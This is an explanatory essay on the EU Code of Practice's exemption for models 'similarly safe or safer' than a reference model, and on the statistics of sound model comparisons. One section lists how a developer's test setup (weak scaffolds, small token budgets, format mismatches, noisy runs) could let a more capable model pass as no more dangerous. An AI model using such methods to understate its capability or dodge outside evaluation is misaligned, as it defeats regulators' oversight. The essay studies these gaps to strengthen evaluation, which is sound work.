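The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code that covers the most advanced models. Its Appendix 2 lets a developer skip some duties if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a "safe reference model". Developers apply this test to each risk separately, so a model may pass for biological weapons risk but not for cyberattack risk.

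An older model can serve as the reference for a risk if it meets three conditions:

- It was on the market before the Code's publication, or its developer has completed the Code's full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent a report to the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces the rules.
- The developer of the new model knows enough about the older model's design, abilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a company's own models.
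- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model then has to meet three conditions of its own:

- The developer doesn't foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- On "light-weight" benchmarks of general ability and of the dangerous ability in question, its scores are all lower than or equal to the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error".
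- There are no known differences in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could materially increase the risk, and no other reasonable grounds to believe that it has increased.

A model that qualifies frees its developer from several duties:

| Duty | When it falls away |
|---|---|
| Have independent outside experts evaluate the model | For each risk on which the model qualifies |
| Give outside evaluators free access after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | For each risk on which the model qualifies |
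| Update the report on a top model at least every six months | If the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified |
| Publish a summary of the report | If the model qualifies (the text doesn't specify for how many risks) |

The developer still has to assess the model itself and explain to the AI Office how it meets the conditions. The public may never see that explanation. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another one or carry out the duties it skipped.

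The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines since 2 August 2026. Its questions and answers about the Code, updated that July, mention neither an amendment to Appendix 2 nor guidance on it. Later publications deal with other parts of the Code. For example, the Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the rules on who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. In late November, the experts who advise the AI Office were still working out the scope of their first project on evaluations, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. For now, developers seem to have to decide for themselves what "negligible" means.

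### What equal scores leave open

Suppose an old and a new model both score 80%, each on its own random sample of 198 questions from the same pool. The standard error of the difference between them is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\times0.80\times0.20}{198}}\approx0.040$$

or 4.0 percentage points. Only an advantage for the new model matters here, so a one-sided 95% limit is enough, and it lies 1.645 standard errors above the observed difference. The observed difference is zero, so the new model could really be up to 6.6 points better.

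A lead that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the new model is equal to the old one, because a lead can miss significance just because the test is small. Suppose the new model scored 86% and the old one 80%, and this 6-point lead narrowly missed significance in a one-sided test. The true lead could still be as large as 12 points.

To show that a difference is negligible, the developer has to choose the largest advantage it would accept and then show that the data exclude anything larger. Statisticians call this an equivalence test, or a non-inferiority test when only one direction matters. The table compares the two rules when the old model's true accuracy is 80%. The strict rule requires the data to exclude a lead of 2 points or more at 95% confidence:

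| Questions per model | New model is 5 points better: passes "no significant lead" | New model is 5 points better: passes the strict rule | Models are equal: passes the strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 84% | 2% | 8% |
| 198 | 63% | 1% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 10% | under 0.1% | 30% |
| 5,000 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 80% |

A developer can make a stronger model more likely to pass under the first rule by using fewer test questions. The strict rule gives developers whose new model is no better a reason to test more thoroughly, because small tests mostly hurt them.

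The Code's phrase "within a negligible margin of error" could mean that any lead inside the error bars counts as zero, or that the error bars themselves have to be negligible. The second reading makes more sense. Under the first, the word "negligible" would add nothing, and almost any lead on a ten-question test would count as zero because the error bars would be so wide.

### How many questions it takes

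The number of questions each model needs under the strict rule is

$$n=\frac{(1.645+0.84)^2\times2p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

Here $p$ is the accuracy of both models and $\delta$ is the largest acceptable advantage. The 1.645 comes from the 95% confidence level. The 0.84 comes from a power of 80%, meaning an 80% chance that the test succeeds when the models are equal. With $p=0.80$ and $\delta=0.02$, the formula gives about 5,000 questions per model, or 25 times as many as GPQA Diamond has.

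The number of questions needed depends heavily on how large a lead is acceptable. About 800 are enough to rule out a 5-point lead. But if the new model is really 1 point better, ruling out a 2-point lead takes nearly 20,000, because its true lead is only 1 point below that limit.

Giving both models the same questions lowers these numbers, since questions that both get right or both get wrong don't add to the difference in scores. If $f$ is the share of questions that exactly one model gets right, $f$ replaces $2p(1-p)$ in the formula. For two unrelated models with 80% accuracy, $f$ would be 32%. If they disagree on only 10% of the questions, as two versions of one model might, about 1,550 questions are enough. At that rate, equal scores on 198 shared questions would not rule out a true advantage of up to 3.7 points.

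The new model also has to meet the condition on every benchmark. If a new model just as capable as the old one has an 80% chance of passing each of five independent tests, it has only a 33% chance of passing all five. With no tolerance, that chance falls to about 3%, because the new model would have to score no higher than the old one on all five. The Code therefore has to allow for small leads, and it lets developers disregard minor increases in ability that don't materially increase the risk.

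### How a stronger model could earn the exemption

These calculations cover only random error. A developer could run a test with 5,000 questions, treat both models identically and still exempt a stronger new model because the setup holds it back.

The scaffold is one possible reason a new model's score understates its capability. Suppose engineers have spent a year adapting a scaffold to the old model, which scores 60% with it. The new model scores 59% with the same scaffold but would score 68% with tools that suit it. A 9-point loss is plausible, since changing the scaffold has moved scores on coding benchmarks by more than that.

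An equal token limit can also put the new model at a disadvantage. If its tokenizer splits text into more tokens, as Claude Sonnet 5's does, it can write less text within that limit. If this lowers its score by 3 points, a 3-point advantage over the old model would not show up in the results.

A small token budget can hide a new model's advantage, because newer models tend to gain more from large budgets. If each doubling of the budget adds 1 point to the old model's score and 4 to the new one's, two models that tie at a million tokens will be 12 points apart at 16 million. Lightweight benchmarks are cheap to run partly because they don't use such large budgets, so they may miss the advantage that a patient attacker would exploit.

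A prompt can unintentionally favor the old model. If the developer wrote the answer instructions for that model, the new one may format some of its answers differently. A new model that gets 85% of the questions right, but gives 6% of its answers in a form that the scoring software can't read, scores 0.85 × 0.94, or about 80%. An old model that gets 80% right and always follows the format gets about the same score.

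Careless testing introduces noise and faults that make differences harder to show. This hinders most researchers, who hope to find a difference, but helps a developer trying to show that a new model is no more dangerous than an old one. If 30% of requests fail for both models and count as wrong answers, for example, true scores of 90% and 80% become 63% and 56%, and a 10-point gap shrinks to 7. Leaked questions can also help the developer if they raised the old model's score, because the new model has to stay below that score.

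Small increases could also add up over several releases. If each new model is allowed to score 2 points higher than its reference and then becomes the reference for the next one, the fifth could score 10 points higher than the original. The Code may prevent this, because a reference released after July 2025 must have completed the full assessment, and an exempted model has skipped parts of it. But the text is unclear about whether an exempted model counts as having completed it.

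### What the Code does about these errors

The drafters anticipated many of these problems and required developers to allow for measurement errors and missing information with "a sufficiently wide safety margin" when they compare scores. If developers take this requirement seriously, the benchmark condition becomes much like the strict rule. Suppose a developer would accept a true advantage of up to 2 points for the new model and tests each model on a separate sample of 198 questions. If the old model scored 80%, the new one would have to score at least 4.6 points lower, or about 75%.

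The Code allows light-weight benchmarks, but developers must run them under the same rules as their other safety evaluations. These rules require state-of-the-art elicitation, which may include adapting the scaffold, tools, prompts and computing budget. The tests must at least match what the relevant attackers could get out of the model, and the testers need enough engineering support to find bugs and refusals that lower scores. The Code's glossary mentions large samples, statistical power and repeated runs under varied conditions as ways to show that results are accurate. A developer who followed all of these rules and practices would avoid most of the errors above.

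The other two conditions cover some dangers that benchmarks miss. If the new model refuses fewer dangerous requests or can use a new tool, and that difference could foreseeably increase the risk materially, the developer can't claim the exemption on scores alone. But these conditions depend on what the developer knows, and a company that has tested its new model in a poor scaffold may honestly not know of any difference.

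The rule's main weakness is that the developer runs the comparison, and if the new model passes, the rule no longer requires the outside evaluators who might have found a fault in the comparison. The European Commission, in *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* (October 2026), calls the qualifications and independence of such evaluators crucial for reliable evaluations. The AI Office can ask for more evidence, and sent developers its first formal requests on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), but it may not have the capacity to repeat the tests. In an open letter described by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, three civil-society groups and others make a similar complaint about the EU's rules in general. They argue that the most demanding duties depend on what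 developers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims such as evaluation results.

There is still a good case for an exemption. The Code says that effort should be proportionate to the risk and that developers need not repeat assessments that remain valid. It lists at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, and outside evaluators also need access, computing power and staff. Few organizations can do this work well. If they had to test every cheaper or slightly modified version of a model, they would have less time for the ones most likely to be dangerous. CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University, also judges the chapter as a whole to be stricter than developers' earlier practice, although it criticizes how little the chapter requires them to publish.

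The exemption works best when the new model is clearly weaker. If a smaller model scores 60% and its reference 80%, 198 questions per model are enough to show with 95% confidence that the smaller one is at least 12 points worse, even if the two models answer different questions. A modest fault in the setup wouldn't change the conclusion. If the two models score about the same, a developer should either retest both with much more effort or bring in outside evaluators. Outside evaluation is probably better, because thousands of extra questions in the same setup can't reveal that the setup is lowering the new model's score.

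## How can a comparison between models be made sound?

An evaluator can avoid most of these errors by making a few decisions in the right order:

1. Write down the claim that the comparison should support.
2. Choose between matched conditions and the best effort for each model.
3. Fix the questions, settings, scoring rule and statistical test before seeing any results.
4. Run the models, including an older one that already has a published score.
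5. Read a sample of the transcripts, fix any faults for every model, and rerun.
6. Report the difference with its uncertainty, along with the setup and how much the result changed between setups.

### Choosing the question and the design

"Which model is better?" is too vague to test. "Does A fix more bugs than B in our company's scaffold for $2 per task?" can be tested under matched conditions, while "Could a skilled attacker get more out of A than out of B?" requires a best-effort test of each model. The question also determines how much testing is enough. A buyer choosing between two finished products can test each one as sold, but a researcher making a claim about the models needs to test them in several scaffolds, because Hardy and colleagues found that agent benchmarks rank models less reliably than they rank complete systems.

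For a best-effort comparison, evaluators can give each model the same number of engineer hours, try the same number of prompts and scaffolds, and spend the same amount of money on trial runs. It makes sense to start each model in the setup its developer recommends and tune it on questions separate from the test. Equal hours don't guarantee equal elicitation, because engineers who use one model every day will get more out of an hour with it. Swapping the engineers between models halfway through reduces this problem. If one model's score is still rising when the hours run out, evaluators should report that, because its final score probably understates its ability more than the other's does.

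Giving both models the same scaffold doesn't make a comparison sound either, because the scaffold may help one model more than the other. Zhang and colleagues, who argue that nobody should compare agents without describing their scaffolds, give the example of a scaffold that makes a model check its own work. It helps a model that is often wrongly confident more than a cautious one. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) report in *Every Eval Ever* that Claude Code was cheaper on CORE-Bench Hard than the CORE-Agent scaffold for two models from the same developer, Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, but it substantially raised the accuracy of one and lowered that of the other.

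The smallest design that can reveal such an effect is a two-by-two grid, in which both models are tested in both scaffolds. If one model leads in both, its lead doesn't depend on which of the two scaffolds is used. If each model leads in a different scaffold, there is no single answer, and the evaluator should report both results.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

An evaluator who has already seen the results can pick a prompt, benchmark or rule for excluding failed runs that favors a preferred model, perhaps without noticing. Writing a short plan before testing prevents much of this. The plan should state the main score, which pairs of models to compare, how to handle unreadable answers and the smallest lead that would matter.

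That smallest lead determines how many questions the test needs. Miller gives a formula for an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of $\delta$ at the usual 95% confidence level:

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times v}{\delta^2}$$

Here $v$ is the variance, across questions, of the difference between the two models' scores. In Miller's example, $v$ is 1/9 and the smallest lead of interest is 3 points, so the test needs 969 questions. If each model answers each question once, $v$ is roughly the share of questions that exactly one of them gets right. If that share is 14%, detecting a 2-point lead takes about 2,700 questions. An evaluator with only 500 questions can therefore tell, before spending any money, that the test will probably miss a 2-point lead.

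### Comparing answers question by question

Suppose models A and B answer the same 500 questions, and A scores 80% and B 78%. Their answers divide up like this:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 360 | 40 |
| A wrong | 30 | 70 |

An analyst who knows only the two totals has to treat the scores as independent. The standard error of the difference is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.80\times0.20+0.78\times0.22}{500}}\approx0.026$$

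or 2.6 percentage points. A paired analysis looks only at the 40 + 30 questions, or 14%, that exactly one model got right. With $f$ for that share and $d$ for the difference in scores, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{f-d^2}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.14-0.02^2}{500}}\approx0.017$$

or 1.7 points. The 95% interval for A's lead runs from −1.3 to 5.3 points with pairing and from −3.0 to 7.0 without it. Neither analysis shows a difference between the models.

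With a slightly larger lead, pairing would determine whether the result is significant. If A alone had been right on 45 questions and B alone on 25, A would have led by 4 points. That lead is 2.4 standard errors with pairing, which is significant, but only 1.6 without it, which is not. Pairing only requires keeping each model's answer to each question.

Outsiders often have only the total scores, but they can estimate the paired standard error with a rule of thumb. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many benchmarks, the paired standard error of a difference is about the same as the standard error of one model's score, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. In the example above, the rule gives 1.8 points, close to the true 1.7. The rule describes typical pairs that answered each question once, so it can be far off for two models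 that are unusually similar or different.

### Related questions and repeated runs

These formulas assume that the questions are independent, but many benchmarks include several questions about one passage, or one question translated into several languages. A model that misunderstands the passage may get all of its questions wrong, so ten such questions carry less information than ten unrelated ones.

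Clustered standard errors correct for this. Let $d_i$ be A's score minus B's on question $i$, and $\bar d$ the average of these differences. The analyst adds up the deviations within each cluster $c$ before squaring them:

$$SE=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_{i\in c}(d_i-\bar d)\Big)^2}$$

The standard error grows when deviations within a cluster tend to have the same sign, because their sum is then large. If every question is its own cluster, the formula reduces to the ordinary paired formula.

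Correcting for related questions can greatly increase the standard error. When Miller applied this correction to individual models' scores on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error tripled from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The test was therefore about as precise as one with 1,000 unrelated questions. On MGSM, which has 250 math problems, each in ten languages, the standard error nearly doubled.

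Repeated runs work best in combination with pairing. Wang calculated the smallest significant difference on HumanEval's 164 problems for two typical models with about 50% accuracy:

| Analysis | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many runs | 8 points |
| Paired, one run | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many runs | 2 to 4 points |

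The combination works so well because pairing removes most of the noise from the choice of questions, leaving mostly randomness in the answers, which averaging reduces. Wang saw the same effect on SWE-bench Verified with two training runs that started from the same model. With one answer per question, one run led the other by 1.7 standard errors, which is not statistically significant. After averaging over five successive saved versions of each model, the lead was 3.5 standard errors.

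The analyst should average the scores from repeated runs of each question and then treat each question as one observation. Counting five answers to each of 100 questions as 500 observations makes the error bar too small.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 as a way to remove randomness with less compute. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly at temperature 1 is spread evenly between 33% and 100% across true-or-false questions, so its expected score is 67%. At temperature 0, it always gives its likelier answer, and its score rises to 75%. The evaluator has then measured a different quantity. Scores also vary more between questions, so the result depends more on which questions were chosen.

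### Correcting for many comparisons

A leaderboard with six models contains 15 pairs, and one with 20 contains 190. At 95% confidence, each test of two equally good models has a 5% chance of finding a false difference, so the chance of at least one false difference rises with the number of pairs tested. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions, and at least one of the six pairs looked significantly different in 19% of the simulations.

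The Bonferroni correction is the simplest remedy. It divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, which lowered the rate in the simulation to 4%. Holm's method applies the same limit to the strongest result and relaxes it step by step for the others, so it finds at least as many differences as Bonferroni. *evalci* applies such corrections to every pair of models, so that users can't correct only for the few comparisons they choose to report.

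Mandujano Reyes also compared six small open models that scored between 24% and 29% on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before the correction and three after it. One of those three narrowly failed under another reasonable analysis, with a p-value of 0.0034 against a limit of 0.0033, so decisions should not depend on which side of that limit a result falls.

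An evaluator who cares about only one pair can avoid the correction by naming that pair in the plan.

### Sampling prompts, scaffolds and budgets

None of these statistics account for variation in the test setup. If all the runs used one prompt, the error bar doesn't measure how the models would do with another. Evaluators can address this by testing several setups, just as they test many questions, and reporting the spread of scores.

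Zhang and colleagues did this with three models of similar ability in three scaffolds, on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The minimal scaffold had no retries, the improved one added retries and a compressed history, and the full one also checked the model's work and could undo mistakes. Each score is the average of two runs:

| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
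| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% | 59.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% | 58.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% | 57.2% |

They compared how each pair of models ranked under each pair of scaffolds, and the order reversed in six of nine comparisons. The models' scores are so close that chance could produce many of these reversals. If 13% of tasks change outcome when an agent is rerun, as Liu and Han found on hard tasks, the gap between two of these averages has a random error of about 2.5 points. Most of the gaps between models within a scaffold are no larger than that. The gains of 8.5 to 13 points from the minimal to the full scaffold are too large to be chance. The full scaffold therefore helped all three models, but the test can't show which model is best.

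Choosing similar models makes the scaffold effects look large relative to the differences between the models, as in the researchers' SWE-bench Pro example. The researchers also built these three scaffolds to differ.

Using a wider variety of tasks also makes a comparison more reliable. Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine agent benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of a model ranking from 0.44 to 0.75, while adding unlimited tasks to the same benchmark would raise it by at most about 0.10. These are projections from a statistical model, and they apply to claims about agents' ability across many kinds of work, so someone who cares only about web browsing would gain little from adding coding tasks.

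An evaluator can write ten prompts and assign one at random to each question, giving both models the same prompt for that question. This takes no more runs than using a single prompt. The questions that share a prompt then form a cluster. With only ten clusters the error bar is rough, but it reflects some of the variation that using a single prompt would miss.

Evaluators should plot scores against cost instead of averaging across budgets, because the reader usually has a particular budget in mind. If model A scores higher than model B at every cost tested, the ranking holds over that range. If the curves cross, the evaluator should report where. A curve can also distinguish agents that have the same score. On CocoaBench, a test of general-purpose agents that Batzner and colleagues analyzed, GPT-5.4 was as accurate in the Codex scaffold as in OpenClaw, but Codex was cheaper and faster.

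### Bridge runs

When the setup has changed since an older model's test, the evaluator can rerun the older model in the new setup. Suppose the old model's published score is 70% and the new model scores 78% with updated test software. If the old model scores 75% when rerun with the updated software, 5 of the 8 points came from the setup and 3 from the model.

If the developer has withdrawn the old model, the evaluator can run the new one in the old setup. If the old setup is gone too, the evaluator can use a third model with results in both setups to estimate how much the change in setup shifted scores. This assumes that the change affected the third model and the withdrawn one equally. Repeating the estimate with several such models gives some idea of how wrong that assumption might be.

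The evidence for bridge runs is mostly indirect. In the closest test, Batzner and colleagues reran three older models on 14 benchmarks from Stanford's HELM project and compared the results answer by answer with the official ones. Most scores matched. On one benchmark, however, the two runs used different questions because the order of the data had changed. On another, the official answers of a model called Pythia were empty and had scored zero, while the rerun produced real, mostly wrong answers. Comparing a new model with Pythia's official zero would have overstated the new model's gain.

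### Reading transcripts

Anyone who opens the records can easily spot faults like the empty answers. If a fault affects 5% of a model's answers, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of containing at least one example. The sample should include answers marked right as well as wrong, since answers that rely on a leaked solution are found among those marked right.

When an evaluator finds a fault in the test setup, the safer course is to fix it for every model and rerun all the affected tasks, whatever their first result. Rerunning only one model's failures can only raise that model's score. Anyone who has to judge whether a run was valid should do so without knowing which model produced it.

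### Equal practice before testing

Even when test setups match, a model has an advantage if its developer trained it on tasks like those in the test. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose giving every model the same practice on such tasks before testing. They compare the advantage to that of runners who had trained at high altitude before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organizers didn't ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up. In the researchers' data, Qwen 1.5 at first looked clearly better than Llama 2 and Pythia. After equal practice, the three model families scored about the same for the same amount of training computation.

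Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried this with 61 open models on 24 benchmarks. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, to measure how well the benchmarks' rankings agreed. Practice raised the average τ from 0.52 to 0.76, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. On average, two benchmarks put a given pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time before practice and 88% after it. Practice also raised the agreement between rankings by loss, measured in bits per byte, and rankings by task score from 0.48 to 0.74.

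Better agreement doesn't prove that the new ranking is right for every purpose. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and after practice their order largely followed the amount of computation used to train them. It is still unclear whether practice also helps to rank today's leading models, which are much closer together. A buyer who will use a model as it comes should care about its score without practice, while the score after practice matters more to a company that plans to train the model further, or to a safety team worried that an attacker will.

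The choice of practice material can also bring back the problem that practice is meant to solve. Wang and Heckel trained one small math model on 1,000 examples from different sources, and its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the source. Their method reveals the answer to only one question and otherwise rewards the model for matching its own most common response. Changing that question moved the score by less than a point.

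A theoretical result also supports giving models equal practice. *Leaderboard Incentives*, a 2026 conference paper, treats benchmarking as a game between developers and proves that current benchmarks have no Nash equilibrium, a state in which no developer can gain by changing only its own strategy. If evaluators tune every model before the test, then under mild conditions there is exactly one equilibrium, in which the models are ranked by their underlying quality.

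The main obstacle is access. Evaluators need to train the models, which some commercial developers don't easily allow, and many newer benchmarks come without training data.

### What disclosure can and can't do

Readers can check little of this unless evaluators publish the details. Every Eval Ever, the project that Batzner and colleagues describe, offers a standard file format and a public database for test results. Each record includes who ran the test, how they accessed the model, which settings they used and what the score means. It can also include the model's answer to every question, so outsiders can do the paired analysis themselves. By May 2026, the database held more than 200,000 results from 31 formats.

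The project also shows how much information is missing from existing results. The service or software that ran the model is unknown for 98% of the results. On average across the 31 formats, 23% of records include the temperature. The project accepts incomplete records and marks the gaps, because requiring complete records would exclude most existing results. When two sources disagree, as they did about LLaMA's MMLU score, it keeps both results.

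For agents, Zhang and colleagues propose a "Harness Card" that describes the scaffold under seven headings:

- execution, including step limits
- tools
- context, meaning what the model gets to read
- scheduling, such as the rules for retries
- observability, meaning which records the scaffold keeps
- verification of the model's work
- governance, such as permissions and human approval

They also ask evaluators to report how often the order of two models reverses between scaffolds.

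Both schemes can show readers that two scores aren't comparable, but they don't make the scores comparable. A reader who learns that A ran in one scaffold and B in another still doesn't know how B would do in A's. Even a complete record may be untrue, or the developer may have tried twenty scaffolds and described only the best one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure may not stop such selection, and that there is no accepted way to measure how different two scaffolds are. Batzner and colleagues also couldn't always explain why a rerun differed from the official result, because details of how the model had been served were missing.

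### Cost, secrecy and time

Testing two models with every combination of three prompts and two scaffolds, five times each, takes 60 full runs, which is expensive. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports that reproducing the results in the Every Eval Ever database would cost up to $370,000, even without agents, reasoning models or repeated runs. Sharing results saves some of this money. For a single comparison, paired analysis and reading transcripts should come first because they cost almost nothing extra. A bridge run requires one more run of an old model. A full grid of models and scaffolds is worth the money mainly when the models are close and the decision is important.

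Questions and transcripts from tests of dangerous abilities need to stay secret, because publishing them could help an attacker and would spoil the test. But a developer can safely publish much of what a reader needs, including the number of questions, the token budget, the hours spent on elicitation and the four counts of the paired table (both right, only A right, only B right, both wrong). An outside reviewer can check the rest in confidence.

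Evaluators often have little time to test a new model before its release, but they can do much of the work before they get access, by writing the plan, testing the software and running the old models in the new setup. They can't prepare elicitation for a model that nobody outside the company has used. If time runs out, they should report the score as a lower bound and keep testing after the release.

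### A checklist for reading a published comparison

| What to check | What to do if the answer is no or missing |
|---|---|
| Did both models run in the same scaffold with the same tools? | Read the gap as one between two products, not two models. |
| Did they answer the same questions under the same scoring rule? | Don't subtract one score from the other. |
| Is the lead more than twice $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$? | Treat the models as tied. |
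| Did the evaluators name this comparison in advance? | Ask how many other models and benchmarks they tried, and demand a larger lead. |
| Is the token, time or money budget close to yours? | Look for a curve, since the order may change at your budget. |
| Did the lead hold with several prompts or scaffolds? | Don't rely on a lead of a few points. |
| Did someone rerun the older model in the current setup? | Don't credit the whole improvement to the new model. |
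| Does the report count unreadable, cut-off and failed answers? | Distrust surprisingly low scores. |
| Did both models get the same elicitation effort? | Treat the neglected model's score as a lower bound. |
| Are the questions new, private or equally familiar to both models? | Look for a newer test before inferring broad ability. |
| If the comparison uses loss, is it in bits per byte on the same text? | Ignore it, unless the models share a tokenizer. |
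| If the claim is "no better", do the data exclude a lead that would matter? | Treat the question as open. |
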